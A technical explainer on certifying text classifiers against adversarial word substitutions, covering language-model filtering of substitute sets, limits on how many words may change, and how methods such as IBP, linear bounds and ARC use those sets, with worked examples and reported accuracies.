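Ranking keeps the top four of eight candidates however well they fit, so it can keep words that don't fit and discard words that do. It removes nothing when a word has four or fewer neighbours. A threshold can keep or reject every candidate, which suits a test of whether words belong in a sentence. But the threshold has to be chosen, and its effect depends on the scale of the model's scores, whereas a ranking depends only on their order.

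The threshold is also relative to the original text, so it is lenient where the original is already odd. One review in the appendix of Jia and colleagues' paper contains the slip "count how times I 've seen it". The attack replaced "times" with "period", and the filter allowed it. Presumably almost any noun is improbable after "count how", so "period" was not much less probable than "times".

Software versions of the ranking filter can use even less context. TextAttack's *Google 1-Billion Words Language Model* code ranks candidates by their probability after the single preceding word, so it would probably give "interim" a good score after "The". The first word of a text has no preceding word, so the code's index points to the last word instead. A builder who reuses this code should handle the first word separately.

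Many attacks have no language-model filter. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) lists 16 attacks, and only three have one. Two of those are versions of the genetic attack, but the settings of OpenAttack's version don't include a language model. An attack without the filter may use substitutions outside the filtered set, so its result is not an upper bound on robust accuracy over that set.

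### Why rescoring leaves no fixed set

The genetic attack makes its changes over many rounds. It starts with 60 altered copies of the text, each with one swap, and favours copies for which the classifier gives the wrong label a higher probability. It then combines pairs of copies, taking each word at random from one or the other, and makes another swap in each new copy. For each swap, the attack picks a word, looks up its neighbours, ranks them in the copy's current text, and keeps the top four. It inserts whichever of the four most increases the probability of the wrong label.

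Because the ranking uses the current copy, the words allowed at one position depend on earlier replacements at other positions. In "The actor was good", for example, "were" is a poor replacement for "was", but it fits well if the attack has already replaced "actor" with "actors". A replacement can also rule out words that were allowed before. The third position therefore has no single list of allowed words, although the definition of S(x,i) requires one.

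If the perturbation set were defined as every text that the attack could reach through permitted swaps, checking whether a text belongs to it would require searching for a sequence of swaps that produces that text. The set would also no longer consist of all combinations of words from fixed lists, so certification methods that take such lists as input could not use it. Jia and colleagues call the result a "hard-to-define attack surface".

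Rescoring also does little to stop meaning from drifting over repeated substitutions at the same position, since each new word may fit the sentence as well as the last. A limit on the drop in log-probability wouldn't stop the drift either if the filter compared each new text with the previous one. Three successive swaps at one position could each lower the log-probability by 4 nats and pass a limit of 5, although the final text would be 12 nats below the original, or about 1/160,000 as probable.

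Jia and colleagues prevent this drift by allowing only one replacement per position, and they compute both the neighbours and the language-model scores from the original text. The sets S(x,i) are therefore complete before any attack or proof begins, and every combination of allowed words belongs to the perturbation set.

This also saves computation. An average IMDB review has 229 words, so scoring the original word and eight neighbours at every position takes at most 2,061 queries, and the results can be reused for every classifier. With the settings of Alzantot and colleagues, the genetic attack may make 1,240 swaps per text and score up to eight candidates for each, or up to 9,920 in total, and it must be run again for each new classifier. TextAttack's documentation describes the original attack's language model as very slow and recommends the version by Jia and colleagues. Morris and colleagues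 report that storing earlier results makes the original attack five times faster.

TextAttack's version of the later attack does not fully reproduce the fixed sets, though. It uses the same threshold and forbids changing a word twice, but its window of 6 means six words in total, not six on either side of the changed word. Its language-model check also scores a candidate in the altered text and compares the result with the original text, so earlier swaps can still affect whether a candidate passes. The check covers only newly changed positions, so an earlier swap isn't tested again after a nearby word changes. The recipe also turns off the check that would otherwise run after the attack combines two copies.

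As a result, this attack may reach texts outside B(x) and may miss some inside it. Anyone comparing its result with a certified accuracy should first compute S(x,i) and make the attack draw its words from those sets.

### What separate scores miss

The fixed filter tests each substitute with all the other words unchanged. When two substitutes v and w appear together, the total drop is

D(v, w) = D(v) + D(w) + I(v, w)

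where I(v, w) is the effect that the two words have on each other. If they are far apart, I is close to zero and the drops roughly add up. Ten swaps that cost 2 nats each would then make a text about 500 million times less probable, even though each swap alone is well within the limit.

In the review with "count how times", the attack changed 16 of the 66 words and punctuation marks, and every swap had passed the filter. "Jim Carrey shines in this beautiful movie" became "Jim Carrey stars in this handsome movie", which is still readable. The changes are closer together towards the end, where the altered review includes the phrase "I watched this in theatres too many time". Replacing both "so" with "too" and "times" with "time" does more damage than either swap would alone.

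Two substitutions can also be ungrammatical separately but correct together. In "The actor was good", changing only "actor" to "actors" or only "was" to "were" breaks the grammar, but changing both gives "The actors were good". If the filter rejects either substitution, the perturbation set loses this natural sentence. A filter that scores words separately therefore excludes some good texts as well as admitting some garbled ones.

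A builder could limit the total drop in the language model's score for the whole text, but positions would no longer be independent. A certification method that needs independent positions could still run on the larger set without the limit, and its proof would also cover the smaller set, though it would be harder than necessary. Limiting the number of simultaneous changes, as the next section describes, reduces the problem without extra scoring.

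### Dependence on the language model

The meaning of the threshold depends on the model that produces the scores. Jia and colleagues took their model from *Learning to Write*, an earlier text generation project, according to TextAttack's documentation. The model is a recurrent network, which processes text one word at a time while keeping a summary of the earlier words. A different model may give the same substitute a drop of 3 or 7 nats, so keeping τ = 5 with a new model doesn't preserve the perturbation set. The window size also affects the set. TextAttack's component for this model defines the window by its total number of words, five by default, so matching the paper's six words on either side requires a setting of 13.

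TextAttack also offers a filter based on GPT-2, a newer and more capable language model. According to its documentation, the filter uses the probability of the word at the changed position and assumes that the two texts are identical up to that point. GPT-2 predicts words from left to right, so this score covers only the first part of the drop D and leaves out everything after the substitute. "Interim" might well pass after "The", even with the better model. The assumption that the texts begin identically also fails once an attack has changed an earlier word.

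It is better to have GPT-2 score the whole window with each candidate in place. GPT-2 splits uncommon words into pieces, so the builder has to add up the log-probabilities of all the pieces, not just the first. The threshold also needs to be set again, ideally by having people judge a sample of substitutes whose drops in log-probability fall on either side of it.

Antonyms fit the context as well as synonyms do, so even a better language model won't filter them out. The counter-fitted vectors are still needed to exclude them.

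Words outside the language model's vocabulary need separate treatment. The code that Jia and colleagues released leaves such words out of the context window. It gives a candidate outside the vocabulary a log-probability of minus infinity, so the filter normally rejects it. But an original word outside the vocabulary also gets minus infinity, so every candidate in the vocabulary scores infinitely higher and passes the filter. Anyone building substitution sets should handle this case explicitly, for example by allowing no substitutes at that position.

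Capital letters can leave a word without substitutes. The scoring script looks up each word as it appears in the text, while the code for the neighbour sets converts words to lower case first. If the neighbour list contains only lower-case words, "Great" at the start of a review gets no scores and therefore no substitutes, though "great" in the middle of a sentence gets both. The certificate would then leave out swaps that the builder meant to include.

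### Filtering at test time only

Jia and colleagues apply the filter only when they test a classifier. During training, they use every word in N(w) to make the classifier robust to a wider range of changes, instead of fitting it to the words that pass one language model's filter. This also avoids scoring the whole training set.

Training on the larger set doesn't weaken the certificate, because the larger set contains the filtered one. It may reduce accuracy, though, because the classifier also has to give the right label to sentences like "The interim was truly good", which the test will never include. Robust training lowered the clean accuracy of Jia and colleagues' convolutional network on IMDB from 89% to 81%. They don't compare this with training on filtered sets, so it is unclear whether the extra sentences account for any of that loss.

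According to the instructions for Jia and colleagues' code, the same network should reach about 66% certified accuracy on development data without the filter and 72.5% with it. The first figure is for the full development set and the second is for 1,000 reviews, so the comparison isn't exact. But the margin of error for 1,000 reviews is only about 3 points either way, and clean accuracy was almost the same, at 81% and 80%. The filter therefore probably accounts for most of the difference.

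As with robust accuracy, a smaller set can't lower a fixed classifier's certified accuracy under IBP, so the 6.5-point gain comes from an easier test rather than a better classifier. Publishing both figures can help readers compare papers.

The released score files let a builder count how many candidates the filter removes, which accuracy doesn't show. For each review, they list the positions, the candidates and their log-probabilities. A builder can count the candidates whose log-probability drops by more than 5 nats, or try other thresholds, without running the language model again.

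The IMDB files cover only the first 1,000 reviews in each of the training, development and test sets. They also depend on exactly how the NLTK library splits each review into words, so a different version of NLTK can make the code stop with an "Unrecognized sentence" error. Stopping is better than continuing without a filter, which would silently change the perturbation set.

The same issue comes up when a classifier is in use, because the user must run the language model on each new text, with the same settings as in the test, before certifying it over the filtered set. Certifying the text over all of N(w) requires only the word list.

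### The worked example after filtering

Before filtering, "The acting was truly good" had 48 versions, counting the original. Suppose that a language model gives the following drops, which are invented like the neighbour lists:

| Original word | Substitute | Drop in nats | Probability relative to the original | Result at τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acting | performing | 3.1 | 1/22 | Keep |
| acting | interim | 8.4 | 1/4,400 | Remove |
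| truly | really | 0.4 | 1/1.5 | Keep |
| truly | genuinely | 1.2 | 1/3.3 | Keep |
| truly | actually | 2.0 | 1/7.4 | Keep |
| good | decent | 1.5 | 1/4.5 | Keep |
| good | nice | 0.9 | 1/2.5 | Keep |
| good | alright | 5.6 | 1/270 | Remove |

Filtering removes "interim" and "alright", leaving two choices for "acting", four for "truly" and three for "good". This reduces the perturbation set from 48 members to 2 × 4 × 3 = 24. The ranking rule of Alzantot and colleagues would have kept all 48, because no word in the example has more than three neighbours.

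Removing "interim" is clearly right. The other decisions are less clear-cut. "The performing was truly good" is awkward but stays, while "alright" goes even though "The acting was truly alright" is something a person might write. A slightly higher threshold would bring it back:

| Threshold τ | Choices for "acting", "truly" and "good" | Members of the perturbation set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 2 × 2 | 4 |
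| 2 | 1 × 4 × 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 2 × 4 × 3 | 24 |
| 6 | 2 × 4 × 4 | 32 |
| 9 | 3 × 4 × 4 | 48 |

Even at τ = 5, the log-probability of some of the 24 sentences drops by more than the threshold seems to allow. If the drops from individual substitutions add up, "The performing was actually decent" is 3.1 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 6.6 nats below the original, or about 1/735 as probable. Four other sentences drop by more than 5 nats in total. All five replace "acting" with "performing" and change at least one other word.

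## Limiting how many words may change at once

A budget R limits how many words may differ from the original at once, and so how far the drops from separate substitutions can add up. It allows only texts within Hamming distance R of the original, where Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ. In the worked example, five sentences are above the 5-nat threshold. With R = 2, only "The performing was actually good" remains, at 5.1 nats. With R = 1, none remain, because the filter has already tested each substitution on its own.

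A budget also makes whether one word can change depend on how many others have changed, so certification methods that treat positions as independent must either ignore the budget or add a step to account for it.

### Forms of budget

Jia and colleagues set no limit, so an attacker may replace every word that has a substitute. Ye and colleagues include a budget in their definitions, but their experiments set R = L, which has the same effect. Xu and colleagues use a fixed count of up to six words. Alzantot and colleagues limit their attack to a share of the text, namely 20% of the words in IMDB reviews and 25% in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for the inference task. If every word has a substitute, the limits work out as follows:

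| Budget | Source | Changes in a 10-word text | Changes in a 200-word text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Jia and colleagues, Ye and colleagues | 10 | 200 |
| Fixed count of 6 | Xu and colleagues | 6 | 6 |
| 20% of the words | Alzantot and colleagues, IMDB | 2 | 40 |
| 25% of the words | Alzantot and colleagues, SNLI | 2 | 50 |

A fixed limit on the number of changed words is stricter for long texts than for short ones. Six changes can rewrite most of a 10-word sentence, but they affect only 3% of a 200-word review. The experiments differ less than they appear to in the table, because both teams shortened their texts. Alzantot and colleagues cut reviews to 100 words, which allows at most 20 changes. Xu and colleagues cut their inputs to 32 tokens, so six changes affect at least 19% of any text.

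A limit set as a share of the text's words also needs a rounding rule. If the builder rounds down, a 20% limit allows no changes in a text of four words or fewer, so such a text counts as robust whenever the classifier labels it correctly.

Alzantot and colleagues say they capped changes because higher caps would make the attack succeed more often but lower the average quality of the altered texts. They give no evidence for 20% or 25% in particular. Their attack changed 14.7% of the words on average in reviews and 23% in SNLI, so the cap probably limited the attack more on SNLI. The SNLI sentences it could alter average nine words, so the cap usually allowed two changes.

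### Counting the texts within a budget

Let nᵢ be the number of substitutes at position i, not counting the original word. To count the texts with exactly k changes, take every choice of k positions, multiply their nᵢ together, and add up the products. The same numbers appear as the coefficients of tᵏ in

(1 + n₁t)(1 + n₂t) … (1 + n_L t)

The size of the perturbation set is the sum of the coefficients from t⁰ to tᴿ. After filtering, "acting" has one substitute, "truly" has three and "good" has two, which gives

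(1 + t)(1 + 3t)(1 + 2t) = 1 + 6t + 11t² + 6t³

Budgets of 1, 2 and 3 therefore allow 7, 18 and 24 sentences. If all L positions have the same number of substitutes n, the formula becomes

|B(x)| = Σ C(L, k) nᵏ, summed over k from 0 to R

where C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of L. The next table applies it to texts in which every word has four substitutes:

| Budget | Worked example | 20 words | 200 words |
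|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 81 | 801 |
| 2 | 18 | 3,121 | 319,201 |
| 3 | 24 | 76,081 | 84,376,801 |
| No limit | 24 | 5²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10¹³ | 5²⁰⁰ ≈ 6 × 10¹³⁹ |

Most texts in such a set have the maximum number of word changes. In the 20-word case, 96% of the 76,081 texts have exactly three changes, so a random sample from the set provides little evidence about texts with only one.

### Checking every text, and the certified radius

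When the number of words that may change is fixed, the number of allowed texts grows only as a power of the text's length. In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) use this to certify ordinary classifiers by running them on every allowed text. The method needs no special training, works for any network, and gives an exact answer.

The experiments used BERT and a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, with up to five substitutes per word position. The candidates came from HowNet and were narrowed down by the similarity of their word embeddings. The table gives the percentage of texts certified at each limit on the number of changed words. MR is a collection of single-sentence film reviews.

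| Texts (average length) | Classifier | R = 1 | R = 2 | R = 3 | R = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (20 words) | BiLSTM | 64.0 | 42.0 | 28.0 | 22.0 |
| MR (20 words) | BERT | 80.0 | 60.0 | 43.5 | 32.5 |
| IMDB (215 words) | BiLSTM | 84.4 | 68.0 | 54.5 | – |
| IMDB (215 words) | BERT | 87.3 | 74.1 | 61.5 | – |
| SNLI (8 words) | BiLSTM | 43.1 | 23.1 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| SNLI (8 words) | BERT | 28.6 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 6.4 |

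Allowing the same number of changes is a much harder test for short texts. Three changes affect more than a third of an average SNLI hypothesis but 1.4% of an average IMDB review, and a long review usually contains other evidence of the writer's opinion. The percentages Yang and colleagues report are not quite certified accuracies, because the calculation must have excluded some texts. They sampled 200 texts, so each should count for half a percentage point, but the unrounded IMDB and SNLI figures are not multiples of 0.5.

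In practice, running time limits R, the number of words that may change at once. Certifying BERT on an IMDB review took 3 seconds on average at R = 1, 4 minutes at R = 2 and 1 hour 47 minutes at R = 3. Finding a failure at R = 3 took only 8 seconds on average, because the search can stop at the first wrong label.

One can measure how many changes the classifier withstands on each text instead of fixing a budget in advance. Its robustness radius at x is the largest R for which it correctly labels every text within R changes of x. The certified radius is the largest R for which someone has proved this, so it is a lower bound on the robustness radius. A successful attack with k changes gives an upper bound of k − 1.

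An attack that changes fewer words gives a tighter upper bound. Yang and colleagues designed an attack to keep the number of changes small. At each step it keeps the most promising altered texts, then looks ahead for the position where a swap would do the most damage. Against BERT on IMDB, it succeeded on 89.9% of the reviews, changing 4.5 words on average. The average upper bound for those reviews is therefore about 3.5 words. With the same candidate substitutions, TextFooler changed 8.5% of the words in its successful attacks, while the new attack changed 2.9%, so TextFooler would have given much larger upper bounds.

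A list of certified radii is enough to calculate the certified accuracy at every budget R, which is the share of test texts with a radius of at least R. Misclassified texts have no radius and count as failures at every budget. The average radius is less useful because the number of changeable words limits each text's radius. If a sentence has two changeable words and the classifier withstands every combination of substitutions, its radius still cannot meaningfully exceed 2. It is better to record such texts as fully robust and publish the whole distribution of radii.

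A classifier with a small radius can still label most altered texts correctly. Yang and colleagues drew 5,000 random variants of each text, changing up to 25% of the words. For 90.66% of the IMDB reviews, BERT gave the correct label to more than 90% of the variants. The attack had to search for the few combinations that caused errors, so such errors are a realistic concern with a deliberate attacker but much less of one with ordinary variation in wording.

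### Finding the worst changes under a linear bound

For larger budgets, Xu and colleagues avoid enumeration by working with a lower bound on the classifier's margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the score of another label. The classifier is correct if its margin over every other label is positive. Their method computes a number b and vectors a₁, …, a_L such that every text x′ in the perturbation set satisfies

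margin(x′) ≥ b + a₁·e(x′₁) + a₂·e(x′₂) + … + a_L·e(x′_L)

where e(w) is the classifier's vector for word w. The next section explains where these numbers come from. What matters here is that the right-hand side has a separate term for each word.

Xu and colleagues find its smallest value with dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by building up from smaller ones. Let g(i, j) be the smallest possible value of b plus the first i terms when exactly j of the first i words have changed. With no changes, g(i, 0) is simply the value for the original words. Otherwise,

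g(i, j) = min { g(i−1, j) + aᵢ·e(xᵢ), g(i−1, j−1) + min_w aᵢ·e(w) }

where w ranges over the substitutes for xᵢ. The first option keeps word i, and the second spends one change on it. Impossible cases, with more changes than words, count as infinite. The smallest of g(L, 0), …, g(L, R) is the lower bound on the margin for budget R.

There is a shortcut. Let dᵢ be the most that a change at position i can reduce the bound:

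dᵢ = aᵢ·e(xᵢ) − min { aᵢ·e(w) : w ∈ S(x,i) }

This is never negative, because S(x,i) includes the original word. Since the terms do not affect one another, the worst choice is to change the R words with the largest reductions:

lowest bound = bound for the original text − sum of the R largest dᵢ

Sorting the reductions therefore gives the same answer as the dynamic programme. The full recurrence is useful when the threat model adds rules, such as a ban on changing two adjacent words.

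Suppose that the bound for "The acting was truly good" is 1.0, and that the largest reductions are 0.3 for "acting", 0.5 for "truly" and 0.6 for "good". The table shows the dynamic programme at work, with the unchanged words' terms already included:

| Words considered so far | No changes | 1 change | 2 changes | 3 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acting | 1.0 | 0.7 | – | – |
| acting, truly | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | – |
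| acting, truly, good | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

The bound stays positive with one change but not with two, so the method certifies the sentence only at R = 1. The sentence may still be robust at R = 2, since the true margin can be higher than the bound. There are only 18 sentences to check, so running the classifier on all of them would determine whether it is.

### Results on SST-2

Xu and colleagues tested their method on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. They built the substitution sets with Jia and colleagues' code and then added a budget. Their classifiers were an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) and a small Transformer (the type of network BERT is based on). The table gives some of the certified accuracies, in percent. The R = 0 column shows clean accuracy.

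| Network and training | Bounds | R = 0 | R = 1 | R = 2 | R = 3 | R = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary | IBP | 82.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Transformer, ordinary | Forward and backward | 82.0 | 65.0 | 51.2 | 44.5 | 38.7 |
| Transformer, robust | IBP | 78.7 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| Transformer, robust for R = 1 | IBP and backward | 79.2 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 73.9 |
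| LSTM, robust | IBP | 81.3 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| LSTM, robust for R = 1 | IBP and backward | 81.7 | 77.3 | 75.2 | 73.8 | 72.0 |

IBP gives the same certified accuracy for every budget from 1 to 6 because its input intervals let all the words change at once. The Transformer's 76.9% therefore holds with no limit on the number of changed words, and calling it a result "at R = 1" understates the guarantee.

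The forward and backward bounds are linear, so they can use the budget. For the ordinarily trained Transformer, they certify 65.0% of sentences at R = 1 and 38.7% at R = 6, where IBP certifies almost none. The second change lowers the figure by 13.8 points and the sixth by only 0.5. This fits the sorting rule, since each further change reduces the bound by no more than the one before it. Some sentences may also have had no more words to change. The budget doesn't help if the bounds are too loose, as with the ordinarily trained LSTM, for which the same method certified no sentences even at R = 1.

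The results don't show much benefit from training for a small budget. In most runs, Xu and colleagues finished training with plain IBP, which prepares the network for unlimited changes whatever the nominal budget. The exceptions are the networks in the two rows marked "robust for R = 1", which were trained with linear bounds throughout. Compared with the IBP-trained networks, their clean accuracy is only about half a point higher, and their certified accuracy is about the same or slightly lower at R = 1 and 3 to 6 points lower at R = 6.

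Differences this small may also be due to chance. The nominal training budget has no effect on pure IBP training, yet the LSTM reached 78.2% in the run labelled R = 1 and averaged 76.2% over five runs labelled R = 6.

### Using the budget earlier in the network

Huang and colleagues adapt IBP to a budget by changing the shape of the input region. A box that contains every text with one substitution also contains texts with all the words replaced, because a box lets each coordinate vary independently. They use a simplex instead, a shape defined by its corners. One corner is the original text x, treated as one long vector. The others come from the texts p with a single substitution, pushed R times as far from x:

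corner = x + R(p − x)

This region covers every combination of R substitutions. If p₁, …, p_R each change a different word, the text with all R changes is

x + (p₁ − x) + … + (p_R − x)

which is exactly the average of the R corresponding corners. For texts with fewer changes, the original text makes up the rest of the average. The number of corners doesn't depend on the budget, so the filtered worked example needs seven at any R. The first layer processes each corner, and the smallest and largest results become the interval for IBP to carry forward.

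Stretching the simplex also adds points that correspond to no real text. Suppose three words can lower a first-layer value by up to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. With R = 2, the true worst case is a drop of 1.1, while the simplex gives 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and a box gives 1.4. With R = 3, the simplex gives 1.8, while the box gives the exact answer, 1.4.

Xu and colleagues didn't use the simplex because it is worse than allowing every change when the first layer handles each word separately, as in their Transformer. In a convolutional network whose first layer reads k words at a time, the simplex offers no advantage once R reaches k. A builder can avoid the problem by applying the sorting rule to each first-layer value before the activation function. That value is a linear function of the word vectors, so subtracting the R largest reductions gives its exact minimum.

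Huang and colleagues trained for a budget of R = 3 and tested budgets from 1 to 6. IBP needs two passes through the network at any budget. They found exhaustive checking infeasible once R reached 6 for synonyms or 4 for typos.

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, give each kind of change its own budget. An attacker might, for example, delete up to two words such as "the" and replace up to two others with synonyms. Their method, ARC, follows the LSTM's state, its running summary of the text, from word to word. It keeps a separate box of possible states for each number of changes already used. With synonyms only, the box H(i, j) for j changes in the first i words is the smallest one containing both

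- the states after reading xᵢ from a state in H(i−1, j), and
- the states after reading any substitute for xᵢ from a state in H(i−1, j−1).

The recurrence is the same as in Xu and colleagues' dynamic programme, but with a box of states in place of a minimum. The budget now limits the states throughout the text, so the bounds can be tighter before the network produces its output. Each additional budget multiplies the work, so budgets of two deletions and two substitutions require boxes for 3 × 3 = 9 combinations at each step.

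Zhang and colleagues compared ARC with two other training methods on IMDB, using a BiLSTM. One was Jia and colleagues' IBP training for unlimited substitutions. The other, ASCC, trains against harmful mixtures of synonym vectors but provides no proof. With budgets of 1 and 2, they could also compute exact robust accuracy by enumeration:

| Training | Budget in the test | Clean accuracy | Certified by ARC | Exact robust accuracy |
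|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, no limit | 1 | 76.8 | 67.0 | 71.0 |
| ASCC | 1 | 82.8 | 0.0 | 81.5 |
| ARC, R = 1 | 1 | 87.7 | 77.8 | 82.6 |
| IBP, no limit | 2 | 76.8 | 64.8 | 68.3 |
| ASCC | 2 | 82.8 | 0.0 | 80.8 |
| ARC, R = 2 | 2 | 86.3 | 71.0 | 78.2 |

Here, training for a small budget raised clean accuracy by about 10 points, much more than in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Text length may explain the difference, because training for unlimited changes means preparing for dozens of them in an IMDB review but only a few in an SST-2 sentence. ASCC's network was the most robust at R = 2, although ARC could not certify it on any review.

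Certified accuracy can fall faster than actual robustness as more words are allowed to change. Zhang and colleagues tested one LSTM on SST-2, allowing up to R duplicated words and R synonym substitutions per sentence. As R rose from 1 to 3, certified accuracy fell from 63.7% to 49.5%, but exact robust accuracy fell only from 67.3% to 61.9%, so most of the decline in certified accuracy came from looser bounds. At R = 5, ARC still certified 41.7% of sentences, including some with about 10¹⁰ altered versions.

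In randomized smoothing, the budget determines how far an attacker can shift the vote. Replacing a word changes the pool from which Ye and colleagues draw its random variants. Let q be the smallest share of a word's pool that remains when one of its synonyms takes its place. With the R smallest values of q in the text, the share of votes for any label can change by at most

1 − q₁q₂…q_R

The correct label's lead over the runner-up must exceed twice this amount. If q is 0.9 for every word, the required lead is 20 percentage points at R = 1 and 94 at R = 6, and at R = 7 no lead is large enough. Certificates with no limit are possible only because many words share their entire pool with their synonyms, so their q is 1 and replacing them does not increase the required lead.

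### Choosing a budget

A small budget is most useful for limiting how much the meaning changes as substitutions accumulate. Each swap may only slightly weaken the praise in a review, but thirty could leave a text that readers no longer consider positive. A certificate with no limit on substitutions still requires the classifier to give that text its original label. A budget also makes exact checks possible when R is small, and it allowed much higher clean accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

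Limiting the number of changed words does not rule out a single bad substitute. Before filtering, a budget of 1 leaves nine versions of the worked example, including "The interim was truly good". The number of changed words is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. If a review uses "film" ten times, replacing it with "movie" throughout takes ten changes, although the result is a natural paraphrase. A budget of 6 excludes that text but allows an odd version in which only six of the ten have changed.

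The other objection is that real attackers have no reason to stop at six words. How much this matters depends on the classifier. Jia and colleagues counted how many words the genetic attack changed before causing an error. Against the network with certified training, the attack either succeeded after a couple of changes or failed, so a small budget would reveal most of that network's weaknesses. The ordinarily trained network also had many errors that took more changes, including one review that took 15. A test at R = 2 would miss these errors and make the network look more robust than it is against a persistent attacker.

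For most purposes, it is therefore best to report certified accuracy at several budgets, including no limit, along with the number of changeable words in a typical text. Any attack used for comparison must have the same limit. An attack with a 20% cap can change up to 40 words in a 200-word review, so its successes are not evidence against a certificate for R = 6 unless they change six words or fewer.

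## How certification methods use the set

A certification method takes the finished sets S(x,i) as input, but most methods replace each list of words with something easier to calculate with, such as a region of vector space or a pool of random substitutes. The replacement affects which extra cases the proof has to cover, what requirements the sets must meet, and how much one badly chosen substitute weakens the result.

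### Boxes around word vectors

IBP starts from a lower and an upper limit for every number that enters the network. Let e(w)ⱼ be coordinate j of the classifier's vector for word w. At position i, Jia and colleagues use the limits

lower limit = min { e(w)ⱼ : w ∈ S(x,i) }

upper limit = max { e(w)ⱼ : w ∈ S(x,i) }

These limits describe the smallest box that contains the vectors of all the allowed words and has sides parallel to the axes.

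After filtering, the allowed words for "good" in the worked example are "good", "decent" and "nice". Suppose their vectors have two coordinates and lie at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). The box around them is the unit square, which has a corner at (1,1) where no word lies. If the network adds the two coordinates, the largest result for any of the three words is 1, but the largest result in the box is 2.

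The bounds get looser with each layer because IBP assumes the numbers in a layer can all take their worst values at once. In the square, the sum of the coordinates lies between 0 and 2, and the first coordinate minus the second lies between −1 and 1. If the next layer adds these two results, IBP gives a range from −1 to 3. The total is actually twice the first coordinate, so it stays between 0 and 2.

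The certificate covers any word whose vector lies inside the box, so adding such a word to the list does not make certification harder. A word far from the others enlarges the box and makes certification much harder, because IBP combines its extreme coordinates with those of every other word on the list. If the filter had left "interim" among the substitutes for "acting", that word might have stretched the box in many directions.

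IBP requires a fixed list for each position and one vector for each word. Ye and colleagues point out that this rules out models that read characters or pieces of words, such as BERT. But the calculation is fast no matter how many combinations the lists allow. Jia and colleagues certified 1,000 reviews in 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours on the same reviews.

### Learning vectors that fit the boxes

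The method must draw the box before the network combines information from different words, but can do so after any step that processes each word separately. In the example, a step that adds together each word's coordinates gives 0, 1 and 1, so drawing the box afterwards gives the exact range, 0 to 1. Drawing it before that step would give 0 to 2.

Jia and colleagues use this freedom to learn better vectors. They start from the GloVe vector v(w) and compute

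e(w) = ReLU(G v(w))

where G is a linear transformation learned in training and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Only then do they draw the box. Training minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the worst loss that IBP allows, which rewards a G that makes the boxes small. The boxes start at zero size and grow to full size during training. Using full-size boxes from the start lowered the CNN's certified accuracy on development data from 72.5% to 67.6%, and that of a simpler network, which averages the word vectors, from 68.8% to 46.6%.

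Without the transformation, or with the box drawn before it, no CNN reached more than 52.2% certified accuracy on development data. Jia and colleagues also compared the average width of the boxes before and after the transformation, relative to the spread of the whole vocabulary. The transformation narrowed the boxes for 78.2% of the words with neighbours when the model was trained robustly, but for only 54.5% when it was trained ordinarily.

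G adapts to the neighbour lists during training, so a builder can later remove words from the lists, which can only shrink a box, but should be careful about adding any. A new word played no part in training, so its vector may lie far from the others, and the network will probably need retraining.

The main results, in percent, are as follows. "Bag of words" means a network that ignores word order.

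| Task and network | Ordinary training, under attack | Ordinary training, certified | Robust training, under attack | Robust training, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 9.6 | 0.8 | 70.5 | 68.9 |
| IMDB, CNN | 7.9 | 0.1 | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9 | 0.0 | 64.7 | 63.0 |
| SNLI, bag of words | 40.5 | 2.3 | 75.0 | 72.7 |
| SNLI, attention | 40.3 | 1.4 | 73.7 | 72.4 |

After robust training, the two figures are never more than 2.3 points apart, so the boxes are no longer very loose. Robust training lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81% for the IMDB CNN and from 83% to 79% for the SNLI bag-of-words network. The robust CNN reached only 86% accuracy on its training data, and making it deeper or wider did not help. The attack succeeded mostly on reviews the robust CNN had already been unsure about. The CNN had given the correct label more than 70% confidence before only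 14% of successful attacks, compared with 92% for the ordinary network.

Giving all linked words the same representation is a much simpler defence, and it comes close to IBP's guaranteed accuracy of 74.2%. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) tested this defence on IMDB and reported 71.3% accuracy, both clean and robust. That is surprisingly high, given that the largest linked group contains both "good" and "terrible". Presumably the classifier relied on words outside that group, many of which have no substitutes. IBP has a clear advantage in clean accuracy, at 81%, but its 3-point lead in guaranteed accuracy was measured on only 1,000 reviews and could be partly due to chance.

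### Tighter regions: hulls and linear bounds

Dong and colleagues replace the box with the convex hull, the smallest region that contains the words and every point on a straight line between any two of its points. It consists of all weighted averages of the allowed words' vectors:

hull = { Σ cₖ e(wₖ) : cₖ ≥ 0 and Σ cₖ = 1 }

In the example the hull is a triangle. Another common choice is a ball around the original word. The regions give different limits for the sum of the two coordinates:

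| Region | Largest sum |
|---|---|
| The three words themselves | 1 |
| Convex hull | 1 |
| Ball of radius 1 around "good" | 1.41 |
| Box | 2 |

A linear function reaches its largest value over the hull at one of the words, so the hull does not widen the function's true range. A neural network is not linear, so a point between two words may give a worse result than either word.

ASCC, the method of Dong and colleagues, uses the hull for training and provides no certificate. For each training text, it searches the hull for a harmful mixture of words, adjusting the weights cₖ over ten steps, and then trains the network to label that mixture correctly. Because this search may miss the worst point, it does not establish the limit that a proof needs, which no point in the hull can exceed. The ASCC-trained network in the experiments of Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni could therefore be highly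 robust even though ARC did not certify it on any review.

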